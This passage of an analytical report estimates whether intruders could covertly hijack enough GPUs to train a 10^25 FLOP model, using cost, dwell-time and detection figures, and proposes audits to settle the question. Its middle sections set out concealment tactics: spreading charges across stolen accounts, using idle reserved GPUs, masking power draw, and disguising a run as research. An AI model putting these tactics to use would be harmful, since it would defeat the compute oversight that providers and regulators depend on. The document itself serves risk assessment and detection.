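| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
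| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Vantage TX1, a smaller site | 39,000 | 8% | 83% |

The figure for Vantage TX1 is from February 2026, in Epoch AI's history of data-centre sizes.

These equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, while the FLOP totals for hijacked fleets assume 16-bit arithmetic. The difference usually matters little, because chips that are faster in one format tend to be faster in the other by a similar factor. A bigger practical obstacle is that some of the chips are Google's or Amazon's own and need different software from NVIDIA's.

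Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An intruder who avoided all five would still need less than 0.1% of the rest, so it is more useful to ask whether someone would notice than whether enough chips exist.

### What would 7 million H100-hours cost?

The value of the GPU time in a 10^25 FLOP run depends on how the owner rents or sells it:

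| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Value of 7 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $16 million |
| AWS advance reservation, before October 2026 | $4.72–5.19 | $33–36 million |
| AWS advance reservation, October 2026 | $5.97 | $42 million |

The contract price comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The earlier Amazon prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The October price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company has since updated.

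Spread over 90 days, the cost would be roughly $180,000 to $460,000 a day. At that rate, the new charges would exceed Charles Parks's entire bill within three weeks, so one customer would be very unlikely to overlook them for three months.

The intruder could spread the cost among many accounts. If the 320 organisations that lost Amazon access keys to TeamPCP each unknowingly supplied an equal share, each would supply about ten H100s and be charged about $1,150 to $1,450 extra a day at the Amazon prices. A large company might not notice the extra charge for weeks.

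Amazon might notice the intrusions before its customers did. AWS's security engineers identified the November 2025 campaign because they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. An intruder managing 320 accounts would probably automate the work, which would leave similar traces in each one.

Finding the GPUs would also be difficult. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that providers had sold out of GPUs for immediate rental, and that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find. An intruder would need about 50 times as many and, with so little spare capacity, would often have to take GPUs that somebody else was using or waiting for.

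Idle reserved GPUs would be a better target, because using them wouldn't add to a customer's rental bill. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were keeping the GPUs they had because they might not get them back if they gave them up. Some of those GPUs may have been idle at times, but nobody has published how many.

### How long do intruders stay hidden?

The typical intrusion would be too short for a 90-day training run. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

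The median time to detect an intrusion was about nine days when victims discovered it themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them, according to figures quoted by ZeroHunt, a security blog. Endigest, an automated news digest, gives 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. ZeroHunt also describes an intrusion at the medical centre UNMC that lasted 858 days.

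A shorter stay requires a larger fleet:

| Time before discovery | H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 32,500 | 325,000 |
| 14 days | 20,900 | 209,000 |
| 25 days | 11,700 | 117,000 |
| 122 days | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 858 days | 340 | 3,400 |

These times may be too short because they only include intrusions that somebody eventually found. Intrusions that were never found have no discovery date, so they can't raise the median.

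For GPU theft, however, the longest times are probably too optimistic. A spy can copy documents occasionally and otherwise do little, while a training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy day and night. The run also slows the owner's jobs and may add to the bill. Software such as SANSAR can make a GPU appear idle, but it wouldn't change the reading on a separate electricity meter.

A fleet with many owners also gives more people the chance to notice. Suppose that each of 320 owners had only a 1% chance of discovering the intruder during the run, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would is:

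0.99^320 ≈ 4%

If each owner had a 5% chance of discovering the intrusion, the chance that none of them would is less than one in ten million. Each owner's true chance is probably much higher, because half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated came to light within two weeks.

However, one discovery would not necessarily expose the whole fleet. An owner who found a single infected server might assume the software was an ordinary miner and delete it. The intruder would lose a few GPUs and keep the rest. A large, scattered fleet could therefore go unrecorded even if dozens of victims had noticed something, though it is much less likely that none of them noticed anything.

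### Taking over one large cluster

An intruder inside a single large data centre would need to deceive only one owner. The 3,250 H100s needed for a 90-day run have about 0.2% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

Electricity use might not reveal the theft. At about 1,000 watts per chip, Epoch AI's figure for a modern AI chip, the run would draw a little over 3 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, partly because some machines are idle, so an extra 3 megawatts could go unnoticed within the normal variation.

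The software that assigns GPUs to jobs would be harder to fool. The intruder would need to take over an approved user's account, change the software's records or pass the training run off as legitimate research. An employee could pass a run off as research without breaking in.

Frontier developers run so much research that such a job might not stand out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 0.4% of that half. But researchers compete for GPUs, and somebody would probably ask why one project was using thousands of them for three months.

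The documented break-ins at whole research clusters involved far fewer GPUs. In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to target at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). Many of the machines had to go offline.

The security team of EGI, a European research-computing network, described a group moving between academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency on CPUs. But The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that the University of Edinburgh denied mining was involved in the attack on its ARCHER supercomputer. The 2020 attacks show that one group may be able to enter several large research machines within a short time, but not that such a group controlled many GPUs.

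In 2026, intruders broke into Lengau, a South African national supercomputer, twice in one week. The news site MyBroadband suggested cryptocurrency mining as a possible motive, but Lengau had only nine GPU nodes. The site calculated that the GPUs would have earned 51 rand (about $3) a day, while the CPUs could have earned thousands of rand.

Lengau's peak speed is about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would take about 600 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Supercomputer ratings use 64-bit arithmetic, so training in a lower-precision format might be faster, but the gap would still be very large.

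Neither these cases nor the thousand-node Ray cluster comes close to the theft of several thousand H100s. A successful theft from a private AI data centre might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful addition to an incident report would be the number of GPU-hours the intruder used, broken down by chip type. A cloud customer can usually get this from the bill. For a Ray cluster, it may be possible to calculate it from the hardware inventory and job history. Oligo could resolve much of the uncertainty about ShadowRay by publishing the inventories its researchers saw, without naming the owners.

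Cloud providers could publish the same figure for all the hijacked accounts they find each year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own much of the world's AI hardware and rent it out, so their totals would cover a large part of the market. If their combined total for a year was less than 7 million H100-hours, the hijackings they detected could not have supplied a 10^25 FLOP run at 40% utilisation. A higher total would not prove that such a run had happened, because it could consist of thousands of unrelated thefts.

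Finding undetected thefts would take an audit. A data-centre operator could compare the work its GPUs did, measured by electricity use or by counters on the chips, with the jobs it had approved. If an intruder were using 0.2% of a site's GPUs, a random check of about 1,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one hijacked GPU. The auditors would still have to recognise the work as unauthorised, which would be difficult if an employee had approved it under a false description.
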